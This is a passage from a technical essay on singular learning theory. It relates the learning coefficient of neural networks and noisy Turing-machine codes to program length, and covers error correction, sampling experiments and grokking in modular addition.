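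To turn this into a statement about λ, one needs to know that W cannot be large when λ is small. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* gives the fact required, that λ is at least half the number of directions in which the loss rises quadratically. In the tanh network every weight of a unit in use normally supplies such a direction, so W ≤ 2λ. In the linear network the same inequality holds, because a map of rank r takes r(20 − r) numbers and this never exceeds 2λ. Therefore

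K(f) ≤ 2λ · b + A.

This is a form of the claim that a degenerate solution implies a short program, and the proof is elementary for these architectures. It leaves only the number of bits per weight uncontrolled.

If the loss rises quadratically, keeping it within ε of the minimum means knowing each weight to within roughly √ε. That takes ½ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, plus a constant that depends on how steep the loss is. When there are no spare units, W = 2λ and the total is

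2λ · ½ log₂(1/ε) = λ log₂(1/ε),

again plus a constant for each weight. This is the leading term of −log₂ V(ε). So the bound has the same form as the first conjecture in *From SLT to AIT*, in which the program's length is the number of bits needed to locate the weights plus the length of the architecture's description.

A program of this length reproduces the network only to within a loss of ε. For yes-or-no answers on a finite set of inputs, some finite precision is enough to reproduce every answer, as long as no output lies exactly on the boundary between yes and no. But the required precision varies between networks and λ does not limit it, as with the earlier model that multiplied its input by a number with a million arbitrary digits. The bound is therefore useful for comparing networks that all work at the same modest precision, such as eight bits per weight, but is not very informative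 about a network that relies on the low-order digits of its weights.

The inequality W ≤ 2λ can also fail. A loss such as (w − w\*)²⁰ is very flat near its minimum and gives λ = 1/20, but the program must still include w\*. A hundred such weights have a total λ of 5, so 2λ is 10, while W is 100.

The bound proves nothing in the other direction, because a function's shortest program may be far shorter than any list of its weights. The general formula for a 10 × 10 matrix gives 800 bits for the identity map on ten inputs, but a program for that map needs only a few words of code. Repetition widens the gap. If a network contains 100 identical modules that each have λ = 5, the total λ is 500, but a program can describe the module once and add an instruction to use it 100 times. An architecture has to share weights between the copies to get the same saving in λ. A Turing machine does this automatically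 because it uses the same table of instructions at every step, although unused entries in that table can still add to λ.

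## Turing machines placed in a smooth parameter space

Unused entries in a Turing machine's table can't disturb its computation the way leftover weights can in a neural network. But these tables, like bit strings, are discrete, so they have no λ. Clift and colleagues solved this by allowing the entries to be uncertain.

### Finding a machine from examples

Program synthesis means finding a program that produced given examples of inputs and outputs. One can treat it as Bayesian inference, with Turing machines as the hypotheses. Clift and colleagues define a synthesis problem as a probability distribution over input-answer pairs. The problem is deterministic if each input has only one correct answer. In their first example, detectA, the input is a string of As and Bs, and the answer is "accept" if the string contains an A and "reject" otherwise.

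A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head positioned over one square, and a current state. Its transition table has a row for each pair of state and symbol under the head. The row gives the symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays. With three symbols (blank, A and B) and two states (reject and accept), the table has six rows. The two machines below solve detectA, and both start in the reject state on the first letter. One is a natural hand-written solution, and the other came from the 2021 sampling experiments.

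| Symbol, state | Hand-written machine | Sampled machine | Entries of the sampled machine that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank, reject | blank, reject, stay | B, reject, right | state, move |
| A, reject | A, accept, stay | blank, accept, left | state |
| B, reject | B, reject, right | blank, reject, right | state, move |
| blank, accept | blank, accept, stay | blank, accept, left | state |
| A, accept | A, accept, stay | blank, accept, left | state |
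| B, accept | B, accept, stay | blank, accept, left | state |

The sampled machine moves right until it finds an A, erasing letters as it goes. If it finds one, it enters the accept state and keeps moving left. The erasing and the leftward movement are unnecessary, but they don't affect the result because the machine never rereads a square while searching and never leaves the accept state.

### Noisy codes

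Each row of this table has 3 · 2 · 3 = 18 possible contents, so there are 18⁶, or about 34 million, machines of this size. To connect them, Clift and colleagues replace each entry with a probability distribution over its possible values, which gives a noisy code. With s symbols and q states, each row needs s − 1 numbers for the written symbol, q − 1 for the next state and 2 for the move, or s + q in total. The whole code therefore has sq(s + q) numbers, which is 30 for detectA. Ordinary machines are the noisy codes in which every distribution puts probability one on a single value, and they are the corners of the parameter space.

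The code runs on a machine that simulates Turing machines with a fixed set of symbols and states. This machine is not strictly universal, but one can enlarge both sets to include any finite collection of machines. It scans the rows, copies the contents of the matching row to a separate staging tape, and then updates the simulated machine's symbol, state and head position. With six rows, each simulated step takes 65 steps of the simulating machine. The staging tape keeps the simulation synchronized when the current symbol or state is uncertain.

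Each time the universal machine reads an uncertain entry, it draws a new value from that entry's distribution. Running it for a fixed number t of simulated steps gives a probability for each final state. These probabilities define the smooth extension of the universal machine. They are polynomials in the numbers that make up the code, and at a corner they agree with an ordinary run.

The extension treats repeated uses of an uncertain value as independent, which can have odd effects. One of the 2021 examples is a machine that shifts a string left by the number on a counter. Suppose the counter is 2 with probability h and 0 otherwise. If the machine drew the counter's value once, it would shift the string by zero or two places. Under the smooth extension, it shifts the string by one place with probability 2h(1 − h), as if two independent draws had each decided one shift. Clift and colleagues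 accept this because tracking the full joint probabilities would be computationally difficult, and because the rule has a justification in linear logic.

### In what sense programs are singularities

For a deterministic problem, the loss L(w), defined as for networks, is zero only if the noisy code w gives the correct output on every input with probability 1. The corners with zero loss are therefore the ordinary machines that solve the task.

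Other codes also have zero loss. In the sampled machine, every entry for a written symbol can be any mixture of blank, A and B without affecting the answer. The zero-loss codes form flat faces that join many corners, and all lie on the boundary of the parameter space. Choosing any value with positive probability for each entry of such a code gives an ordinary solution. If the resulting machine gave a wrong answer, the noisy code would also have given that answer with positive probability.

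Clift and colleagues call a point a singularity of the loss if the loss is zero there and has zero slope in every direction. They argue that all zero-loss points qualify, because the loss is never negative. That is correct inside the parameter space, but at a corner the loss can have a positive slope, because the space ends there. For example, if a machine gives a wrong answer whenever one entry is misread, and this happens with probability w, then

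L = −log(1 − w) ≈ w,

which has slope 1 at w = 0.

Murfet and Troiani avoid this problem by mixing a small amount of coin-flipping into both the correct answers and the code's predictions. Near a solution, the excess loss then behaves like the average squared probability of error, here w², and every ordinary solution is a singularity. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) confirms that without this smoothing the corners need not have zero slope. In the one-entry example, smoothing lowers λ from 1 to 1/2, because V(ε) becomes proportional to √ε instead of ε.

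### The bound on λ

Suppose that a machine solves a deterministic problem using s′ of the s available symbols, including all those that appear in inputs, and q′ of the q available states. Let R be the smallest value of s′q′ among such machines. It counts the rows that the smallest solution needs. The theorem in the 2021 paper is

λ ≤ ½ (s + q) R,

where λ is the global learning coefficient. It assumes that at least one machine in the space solves the problem within the t steps, and that the prior is uniform.

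The bound holds because the machine never uses any rows beyond the R rows of the smallest solution. If those R rows are fixed at their correct values, the loss stays at zero however the other rows vary. This fixes only (s + q)R numbers, and each adds at most one half to λ, so λ ≤ (s + q)R/2. A row that comes into use only after an error elsewhere can affect the exact value of λ but can't raise it above this bound. The one half depends on the smoothing. Without smoothing, a fixed number can add 1, and the same argument gives only λ ≤ (s + q)R.

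For example, a machine with three symbols and two states fits in a space that allows ten of each. The space has 100 rows and 2,000 parameters, so a regular model of this size would have λ = 1,000. The machine needs only six rows, so λ is at most ½ · 20 · 6 = 60. In general, the bound is d/2 multiplied by the fraction of rows that the machine needs.

R is a number of rows. Each row has 3sq possible contents, so specifying R rows takes R · log₂(3sq) bits, or about 49 bits in the example. For a fixed number of symbols and states, the bound is therefore proportional to the length of the table that the solution needs. Clift and colleagues also identify R with ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant factor that depends on the universal machine, provided that t is large enough.

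Thomas Waring's master's thesis, *Geometric perspectives on program synthesis and semantics* (University of Melbourne, 2021), studies a more general class of synthesis problems. Murfet and Troiani credit both the thesis and the 2021 paper with relating λ to program length. They expect a similar relation to hold for many other smooth extensions, because unused bits will often produce degeneracy.

The bound can be loose. In its own space, detectA needs all six rows, so the theorem gives λ ≤ 15, which is uninformative because it equals d/2. Clift and colleagues lower this to 8 by giving a solution with 14 free directions. Counting only the entries that matter in the sampled machine lowers the bound further. The six next-state entries take one number each and the two moves take two each, for a total of ten. The other 20 numbers are free, so with smoothing λ is at most 5. The same face contains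 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ordinary machines, or one in 576 of all machines of this size. This is the same as the padding argument, except that the free entries are scattered through the table.

The value of λ also depends on the universal machine. Murfet and Troiani describe a universal machine that recognises part of a particular program and looks up the result instead of running that part. The structure of the skipped part then has no effect on the local geometry. They know of no theorem that limits how much such a change to the machine could affect λ, and doubt that anyone could even formulate one. Clift and colleagues see a practical use in choosing the machine, since adding subroutines to it might make some programs easier to learn.

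### Only one direction

The theorem gives an upper bound, so it supports only the claim that short programs correspond to degenerate solutions, not the converse. The proof does not rule out a long table whose entries can vary slightly with little effect on the loss.

For deterministic problems, one can round any zero-loss code to an ordinary table, so some program is always available. That table takes at most sq · log₂(3sq) bits, which is about 25 for detectA. This limit comes from the size of the space, so it is the same for high and low λ.

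When answers are random, the degenerate-to-short claim fails. Return to the machine that shifts a string, and let k be the probability that the first letter is an A. If the second letter is A and the third is B, the first letter after the shift is an A with probability

f(h, k) = (1 − h)²k + 2h(1 − h).

If the correct probability is p, the solutions form the curve f(h, k) = p, and near it the loss rises in proportion to (f − p)². The loss rises only in the direction across the curve, so λ = 1/2 at every solution inside the square, compared with 1 for a regular model with two parameters. Clift and colleagues work out the case p = 1/2. The calculation is the same if p has a million arbitrary digits, although no short program could then produce p.

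### The sampling experiments

Clift and colleagues also estimated λ numerically. At each of five temperatures, they sampled noisy codes from a posterior in which the total loss is divided by the temperature. The slope of the average total loss against temperature estimates λ, by the same Watanabe result as before. They did not use the later smoothing.

The detectA experiments used four datasets of 200 random strings, ten simulated steps per run, and 20,000 samples for each dataset and temperature. Each string had at least four letters, and the maximum length varied between experiments. The table gives the average estimate of λ, with the standard deviation in brackets.

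| Maximum length | Temperatures around log 500 | Temperatures around log 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.1 (3.5) | 6.5 (2.1) |
| 8 | 4.6 (1.2) | 4.4 (1.1) |
| 9 | 5.3 (2.4) | 4.0 (1.9) |
| 10 | 3.2 (1.2) | 3.4 (1.0) |

All the estimates are well below 15, the value for a regular model, and the sampler found the correct machine shown earlier. But the estimates vary a good deal, and they fall as the strings get longer even though the task is the same. Clift and colleagues call the estimates rough and say accurate values would need much longer runs.

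The choice of strings may explain part of the fall. Only about 3% of strings have no A when the maximum length is 7, and under 2% when it is 10. A noisy code can therefore do well by ignoring its input and accepting about 98% of the time. This only requires setting the six next-state probabilities, so the region of codes near this guess has an exponent of at most 3. With a maximum length of 10, guessing adds about 18 to the total loss over 200 strings, which becomes a penalty of about 3 after dividing by a temperature of log 500, or about 6.2. At that temperature each unit of λ adds about 3.5 to the free energy, so if the constants were similar, the sampler would tend to spend more time near guessing codes than near a solution whose λ was higher by one. The estimates of 3.2 and 3.4 may thus describe codes that guess.

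Clift and colleagues had anticipated this kind of problem in general terms. They call a region a siren minimum if it contains no solution but has a lower free energy than any solution because its λ is low. They suggest such regions are one reason attempts to synthesise programs by gradient descent so often get stuck.

The second task, parityCheck, is to accept strings with equal numbers of As and Bs. Despite its name, the task does not involve checking whether a count is odd or even. A hand-written solution repeatedly crosses out one A and one B, returns to the start, and rejects if a letter has no partner. It uses four symbols and six states, so its table has 24 rows and the noisy codes have 240 parameters. The experiments used three datasets of 100 strings, with 42 simulated steps and 2,000 samples. For maximum string lengths of 5, 6 and 7, the estimates of λ were 4.4, 4.0 and 3.9, compared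 with 120 for a regular model.

These estimates are no higher than those for detectA, although the hand-written machine has four times as many rows. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper bound, but it is not evidence that λ rises with program length. It is also unclear whether the sampler reached any solutions, because Clift and colleagues show no sampled machine for this task, and a code that always rejects would be right on at least 80% of the strings.

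### Larger experiments since 2021

No one seems to have repeated the λ estimates on larger machines. In the closest follow-up, Snikkers and colleagues (2026) studied many more machines, but on a similarly simple task. The task is to accept strings of As and Bs that contain an A, and strings of 0s and 1s that contain a 0. The head always moves right and never writes, so only 15 next-state entries can vary, each with five possible values. Of the about 30.5 billion possible machines, 18,980,499 classify all 28 test strings correctly.

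Many of these solutions differ only in entries that they never use. When Snikkers and colleagues set those entries to a standard value, 38,019 distinct machines remained, so each stands for about 500 solutions on average. This directly counts the freedom that the theorem relies on. They then sampled noisy codes around each machine and measured how the loss associated with each table entry responds when one input becomes more common. They did not estimate λ, and because they took the machines from the full list of solutions, the work doesn't test whether a sampler would find the ones with short tables.

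## How errors in a Turing machine's code shape its degeneracy

The bound from program length counts one half toward λ for every number in the rows that a solution needs. But a machine may never use some entries in those rows, and it may recover from a mistake in others. Murfet and Troiani show in *Programs as Singularities* (revised September 2026) that the shape of the loss around a Turing machine depends on which misreadings of its code lead to a wrong answer.

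### Error syndromes and influence functions

For an ordinary machine M that solves the task, we treat the entries in its table as the correct values. Noisy codes near M give a small probability to each wrong value. These probabilities are the coordinates w₁, …, w_d, which are all zero at M. An entry with three possible values has two coordinates, one for each wrong value.

In a single run, the universal machine reads the same entry many times, drawing its value afresh each time. An error syndrome, a term from the theory of error-correcting codes, records for every read whether the machine drew the correct value and, if not, which wrong value it drew. For a given input, the syndrome determines the whole run, including whether its answer is right.

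For example, suppose that a run reads an entry three times, and that each read goes wrong with probability w. Suppose also that the answer is wrong if the first read goes wrong or if both of the others do. The probability of a wrong answer is then

w + (1 − w)w² = w + w² − w³.

For small w this is close to w. The coefficient of w is 1 because exactly one of the three possible single errors leads to a wrong answer.

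The influence function gᵢ(x) is the rate at which the probability of a wrong answer on input x grows as wᵢ increases from zero. Murfet and Troiani prove that it equals the number of syndromes with exactly one error, of type i, that make the answer wrong. It is therefore a whole number, and it is zero if the machine still answers correctly whenever exactly one error of that type occurs.

### Curvature as an average of influences

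When all the coordinates are small, the probability of a wrong answer on x is approximately g₁(x)w₁ + … + g_d(x)w_d. With the smoothing described earlier, the excess loss near M stays within constant factors of H(w), the average over inputs of the square of this probability. H therefore has the same λ as the loss and is flat, to second order, in the same directions. Multiplying out the square gives

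∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2 · (the average over x of gᵢ(x) · gⱼ(x)).

The curvature in one coordinate is thus twice that coordinate's average squared influence. Two coordinates have a mixed term only if there is an input on which a single error of either type can cause a wrong answer.

If no influence function is a weighted sum of the others, H curves in every direction and λ is d/2. Otherwise, the effects of some combination of changes to the coordinates cancel to first order, and H has zero curvature in that direction. The number of curved directions therefore equals the number of linearly independent influence functions.

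The number of linearly independent influence functions can't exceed the number of inputs. With six inputs, each influence function is a list of six numbers, and at most six such lists can be independent. A small set of inputs therefore produces flat directions around any machine with many coordinates, regardless of how the machine works.

### The thirty coordinates of detectA

Murfet and Troiani carry out the full calculation for the hand-written detectA machine, which accepts strings that contain an A. Each of its six rows has two possible errors in the written symbol, one in the next state and two in the move, giving 30 coordinates. The inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB are equally likely. The machine runs for two steps, and its final state is the answer.

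The universal machine reads the table many times even in a two-step run. In the second step, it compares the current symbol and state with each of the six rows. Each comparison uses its own copy of the symbol and state, which traces back to a separate read of the entries used in the first step. Murfet and Troiani find six paths to the answer from each written-symbol or move entry, and eight from each next-state entry. That gives 32 possible single errors per row and 192 for the table. Across the six inputs there are 1,152 cases, and the answer is wrong in only 12.

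Those 12 cases involve six coordinates. The table gives their influence on each input.

| Row | Error | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank, reject | next state: accept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, reject | next state: reject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, accept | next state: reject | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, reject | next state: accept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
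| B, reject | move: stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, reject | move: left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third line is the simplest. If the input begins with A, the machine enters the accept state in its first step and stays where it is. In the second step it uses the row for A and accept. If it misreads the next state there, it wrongly ends in the reject state.

The second line is less obvious. On the input BA, the machine reaches the A in its second step, and misreading the next state makes it reject. On inputs that begin with A, it uses the same entry in its first step, but no single error there changes the answer. If the error affects only the comparison with the row for the symbol A and the state reject, the universal machine wrongly matches that row and records its next state, which is accept. It then matches the correct row, whose next state is also accept. If the error instead affects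 the comparison with the correct row, no row matches and the state stays at accept.

In the fifth line, the machine should move right from the B in BA but stays on it. A single read of this kind can cause a wrong answer in two ways. The universal machine may find a B where the A should be, fail to match the row for A, and reject. Or it may match the row for A correctly and then also match the row for B, which replaces accept with reject.

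Single errors in the other 24 coordinates never change the answer. For instance, the machine doesn't return to a B after moving past it, so what it writes there doesn't matter. It also can't reach the row for the symbol B and the state "accept" unless another error has already occurred.

Let w₁ to w₆ now stand for the probabilities of the six errors in the table, from top to bottom. For small values of these, and with the other 24 coordinates at zero,

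H ≈ ⅙ · [3w₃² + (w₁ + w₄)² + (w₂ + w₄ + 2w₅ + w₆)² + 4w₄²].

The loss has four independent squares, so it curves in only four of the 30 directions. Twenty-four of the others are coordinates with no influence, and the remaining two are combinations of weight changes that cancel. Raising w₅ and lowering w₂ by twice as much leaves every square unchanged, as does raising w₆ and lowering w₂ by the same amount.

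Murfet and Troiani find it remarkable that only four directions are curved. The small input set partly explains this, since no machine could have more than six curved directions here. Twenty-four of the flat directions are individual coordinates, which is more informative because we can trace each one to something the machine does.

The two cancelling combinations do not reduce λ. At M, the probability w₂ is already zero and can't decrease, so these directions point outside the space of noisy codes, as Murfet and Troiani note. Since none of the probabilities can be negative, H is below ε only if each of the six is below some multiple of √ε. Each of the six coordinates therefore adds 1/2 to λ, for a total of 3, although the number of curved directions would suggest 2. By the same argument, λ at any ordinary machine is at least half the number of coordinates with non-zero influence.

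### A bound from error correction

A coordinate with no influence is not necessarily free, since an error there may still do harm in combination with another. Murfet and Troiani give a bound that covers such cases. Select a set J of d_J coordinates and hold all the others at their correct values. Suppose that the machine still gives the right answer on every input after any C or fewer errors of the selected types. Then the learning coefficient λ_J of this restricted problem satisfies

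λ_J ≤ d_J / (2(C + 1)).

The reason is that a wrong answer now requires at least C + 1 errors. If every selected probability is at most r, the probability of a wrong answer is at most a constant times r^(C+1), and H is at most a constant times r^(2(C+1)). H therefore stays below ε as long as r is below roughly ε^(1/(2(C+1))). The codes that meet this condition fill a box with d_J sides of that length, whose volume is

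ε^(d_J/(2(C+1))),

up to a constant. The neighbourhood volume is at least as large as the box, so its exponent is at most d_J/(2(C+1)).

Every solution satisfies C = 0, which gives a bound of d_J/2, the value for a regular model. The bound halves if the solution corrects every error that occurs alone, and falls to a third of d_J/2 if it also corrects every pair of errors.

In detectA, the 24 coordinates with no influence satisfy the condition with C = 1, so λ_J ≤ 24/4 = 6. They do not satisfy it with C = 2, because two errors together can give a wrong answer. Suppose that on the input A, the universal machine's comparison with the last row treats the first step as having written a B. The universal machine then matches the row for symbol B and state accept. If it also misreads that row's next state as reject, the answer is wrong.

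The value of 6 applies only to the restricted problem, in which the six influential coordinates are held at zero. The machine does not correct every single error in all 30 coordinates, so the bound for the whole code is weaker, at 15. Treating the two groups separately gives a tighter bound. The six influential coordinates add at most one half each, so λ ≤ 3 + 6 = 9.

A direct count gives an even lower value. Suppose the next states in the rows for (blank, accept) and (B, accept) are also correct. Then once the machine has accepted, it stays in the accept state whatever it writes and wherever it moves, so the remaining 22 of the 24 coordinates are free. λ_J is therefore at most 1, well below the bound of 6, and λ for the whole code is between 3 and 4. Most of the degeneracy in this example comes from entries that have no effect, as in the padding argument. Error correction involves only two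 next-state entries, which matter only after another error has occurred.

### When a longer program may be more degenerate

The paper grew out of Murfet's earlier essay *Simple versus Short* (2024), which argues that the Bayesian preference for low λ is not just a preference for short programs. An entry that the machine uses normally adds one half to λ, but an entry whose errors it corrects adds less, so two programs of the same length can fit the data equally well but have different posterior probabilities. λ is still related to description length in another sense. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) prove an upper bound on Solomonoff code length in which λ multiplies log n and the description of the model adds only a constant.

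A simple way to correct errors, which *Simple versus Short* mentions, is to run a program several times and take a majority vote. This costs running time. Suppose each run reads a certain entry once and gives the wrong answer if it misreads it. A single run is wrong with probability w, so H is about w² and the entry adds 1/2 to λ. A majority of three runs is wrong with probability

3w² − 2w³.

H is now about 9w⁴, and the entry adds only 1/4. With five runs it adds 1/6.

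The vote also needs code, which occupies rows that were previously unused and so added nothing to λ. Suppose the original program has 100 coordinates, all with some influence, so that they add 50 to λ. If three runs and a vote correct any single error in these coordinates, they add at most 25. Each coordinate that the voting routine uses may add another half. The longer program is sure to have a lower λ if the routine uses fewer than 50 coordinates, but it may have a higher one if the routine uses more.

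Murfet and Troiani regard it as an important open question whether error correction can ever lower λ overall for a Turing machine. Majority voting seems to help if the voting routine never goes wrong, but the noise affects every entry in the table, including those that count the votes. The calculation above may also overstate how well voting protects the original entries. A misread next state can send the machine into any state, including one in the middle of the voting routine, and a misread move can make it overwrite an earlier result. Çapuni and Gács have constructed Turing machines that tolerate faults under some conditions, but that does not establish that the extra rows would reduce λ by more than they add to it.

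Error correction weakens the inference from a low λ to a short table. It does not change the function's Kolmogorov complexity, because the short, uncorrected program still computes the function. If a voting routine of fixed size could protect programs of any length, enough runs would make the original program's contribution to λ arbitrarily small, and λ would depend almost entirely on the routine. Even functions that need very long programs would then have highly degenerate solutions, and the claim that degenerate solutions imply short programs would fail for deterministic tasks, as it already does for random answers. If the routine has to grow in proportion to the program it protects, λ could still track program length to within a constant factor.

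Nobody knows whether ordinary neural network training favours error correction. *Simple versus Short* suggests backup heads as a possible example of error correction. These are attention heads in a transformer that take over part of another head's work when researchers disable that other head.

### Separate control paths

Many programs first sort their inputs into kinds and then run a different routine for each kind. Murfet and Troiani show that this structure is reflected in the curvature. They divide the coordinates into three groups, one for each of two routines and one for the sorting. An error in the first routine cannot affect an input that goes to the second, and vice versa. For every input, an error in at least one of the routines therefore has no effect, so the product of the two effects averages to zero. The second derivatives form the following blocks:

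| | First routine | Second routine | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First routine | can be non-zero | 0 | can be non-zero |
| Second routine | 0 | can be non-zero | can be non-zero |
| Sorting | can be non-zero | can be non-zero | can be non-zero |

The formula for H in detectA is a small example of this pattern. After the first step, the machine is in the accept state if the input begins with A and in the reject state if it begins with B. The coordinate w₃ affects only inputs that begin with A, and the other five affect only inputs that begin with B, so w₃ never appears in the same square as any of them.

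If the sorting never goes wrong, H is the sum of one term for each routine, and their learning coefficients add, as they do for separate modules in a neural network. But if the sorting can go wrong, an input may end up in the wrong routine. Higher-order terms can then connect the two groups, so the zeros in the table do not prove that the learning coefficients add.

### Dependence on the universal machine and the encoding

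Murfet and Troiani think a transition table's geometry depends on how errors enter the run, and therefore on the machine that executes the table. Their extreme case is the universal machine with a lookup table, mentioned earlier. In their view, a program's internal structure belongs to the process of running it, which the table alone does not determine.

Reordering the rows of the table is a less contrived change that also affects the curvature, though it makes no difference to the machine in an ordinary run. In the last error in the detectA table, for example, the machine moves left from the B in BA and finds a blank. During the second step, the universal machine may mistakenly match the row for blank and reject. It then matches the row for A and reject, which comes later in the table, and the correct answer replaces the wrong one. If the blank row came last, the wrong answer would remain,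 and the influence on BA would be 2 instead of 1.

An error in the code can cause a machine that normally halts to run forever. The local geometry can therefore also depend on the maximum number of steps t, even if every correct run finishes long before t.

Murfet and Troiani also chose to encode the universal machine as a proof in linear logic, a system that tracks how often a proof uses each assumption. This encoding determines which reads are independent and how each one can affect the answer. They say that one could specify the same paths by hand without linear logic, and that other encodings might give a different geometry. They claim only to have built one structure-preserving map from Turing machines to singularities, and do not say it is unique. They expect that most other smooth extensions would give no exact correspondence between the derivatives of the loss and errors in the run.

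Comparisons of λ are therefore safest between machines that share a universal machine, an encoding and a cut-off.

### Different algorithms for the same function

Murfet and Troiani use the name structural Bayesianism for the view that a Bayesian posterior can distinguish between algorithms that make identical predictions. Both algorithms fit the data equally well, but the posterior also depends on how the predictions change when the parameters move slightly, which depends on how the algorithm works. For example, suppose two solutions would both have a λ of 10, but one corrects the errors in a single entry, which lowers its λ to 9.75. With 10,000 examples, the odds in its favour are 10,000^(1/4), or ten to one, ignoring constants.

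On this view, the posterior favours programs that have a low λ as well as predicting accurately. A program with a lower λ tolerates more small changes to its code, but it is not necessarily the algorithm a person would have intended, so it may be too strong to say that it predicts "properly". Murfet and Troiani also caution that the smaller terms in the free energy formula may matter a good deal for program synthesis, so λ alone may not determine which program the posterior favours at a realistic sample size.

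Not every difference between algorithms affects the geometry. Murfet and Troiani compare the hand-written detectA machine with the sampled one along the coordinate for misreading the next state in the row for A and reject. In both machines, a single error of this type gives a wrong answer only on BA, so H is about w²/6 and the coordinate adds one half to λ.

Murfet and Troiani suggest that the same reasoning may apply to neural networks. They take this as a reason to develop interpretability, the study of how trained models compute their outputs, as a mathematical science. If they are right, no measure that depends only on the function a solution computes, such as Kolmogorov complexity, can fully predict which solution a Bayesian learner prefers.

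## Memorising and algorithmic solutions to modular addition

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p, so 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. A neural network can fit examples of this task by memorising the answers or by learning the rule. If λ tracks program length in trained networks, a network that has learned the rule should have a lower λ than one that has memorised its examples.

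### Grokking

For a given p, usually a prime, there are p² pairs of numbers to add. Researchers train a network on some pairs and test it on the rest. When the training share is small, the network often gets every training pair right while still failing on nearly all the others. Much later, and sometimes suddenly, it starts to answer those correctly too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

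Definitions of the delay vary. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) requires test accuracy to pass 95% at least 500 epochs (passes through the training data) after training accuracy reaches 100%. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the ratio of the two times instead.

Whether generalisation is delayed depends heavily on the share of pairs used for training. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on 20% of the pairs for p = 97 and reports that networks given larger shares generalise without the delay. Regularisation, such as weight decay, often matters too. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers with p = 113, and those without regularisation never generalised.

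### Adding by rotation

Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe a solution that Neel Nanda and colleagues had found inside a small transformer. The network places each number t on a circle, at the point (cos wt, sin wt), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is called the frequency. It then multiplies coordinates to find the point for a + b:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb,

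sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is largest when c is the correct answer. Adding p to a number brings it back to the same point on the circle, so the network doesn't need a separate step to compute the remainder. Researchers call this method the clock because people add hours on a clock face the same way.

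With p = 113 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. Networks get a larger lead by adding up the scores from several frequencies. If the network also uses k = 40, the correct answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer, which is off by three, scores 1.91, so the lead grows from 0.0015 to 0.089.

Zhong and colleagues also found a variant that they call the pizza. Here the network averages the points for a and b instead of multiplying their coordinates, and its scores are

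|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

ReLU units can compute absolute values easily, but the extra factor is a weakness when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre and all the scores are close to zero. The network has to rely on other frequencies in those cases. In one network with p = 59, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles gave 91.4%.

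Later work suggests that the two methods are less different than they seemed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) finds that first-layer units in both types of network respond to the sum of a cosine wave in *a* and a cosine wave in *b* of the same frequency. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and together they single one out, much as several remainders determine a number in the Chinese remainder theorem. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of trained networks and finds that both architectures have nearly the same first-layer representation, that of the pizza method. It concludes that the clock as first described is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

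The network needs only a few frequencies. A theorem of McCracken and colleagues implies that, for p = 113, six random frequencies give the correct answer a lead of more than 10% of the maximum score with a probability of at least 90%. Eight are enough for a modulus ten times larger. Networks with trainable embeddings (a list of adjustable numbers for each input number) learn only a handful of frequencies. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn about p/2, or 56 for p = 113, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

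### A table of answers and a short rule

Suppose p = 113 and 30% of the pairs, or about 3,830, are in the training set. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so a table of the training answers takes about 26,000 bits. Using a + b = b + a reduces this to about 22,000. The rule needs only a short program for adding and taking remainders, plus seven bits for the number 113. With p = 1,009, the table grows to about 3 million bits, while the rule needs only three more bits.

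The 26,000 bits are not the Kolmogorov complexity of a memorising network. The network and the rule give the same answers on the training pairs, so their complexities can differ only because of their answers to other pairs. When p is large, those answers also have a shorter description, because a program could repeat the training run from the same random seed and reproduce the network exactly. The length of that program would grow only with the number of digits in p. The comparison with a table therefore makes sense only for programs that look up or calculate an answer directly.

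A memorising network isn't necessarily a plain lookup table, either. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) extracts the wave patterns from ReLU networks and builds idealised networks from them. When the original networks had trained on so many wrong labels that their accuracy was 0.40%, the idealised versions reached 95.8%. A network can evidently contain much of the rotation solution without generalising at all.

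DeMoss and colleagues measured description length more directly, by compressing networks throughout training. They rounded the weights and simplified the weight matrices as far as they could while changing the training loss by less than a set tolerance, then ran an ordinary file compressor on the result. In regularised networks, the compressed size rose during memorisation and fell as the network generalised, but in unregularised ones it stayed high. This is better evidence about program length than λ, because the compressed file and its decompressor together are a program for an approximate copy of the network. But a guarantee about test error would have required files of a few thousand bits at most, and the files were still larger than that, so the compressor did not recover anything close to the short rule.

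### The 2023 measurements

Panickssery and Vaintrob made early measurements of λ on this task at a hackathon in October 2023, and published the code as *DevInterp / use of SGLD to estimate learning coefficient*. SGLD, or stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is the noisy walk described earlier. Their example network has p = 53, 12 embedding numbers for each input and one hidden layer of 48 smooth units. They took λ to measure information complexity, or in effect program length.

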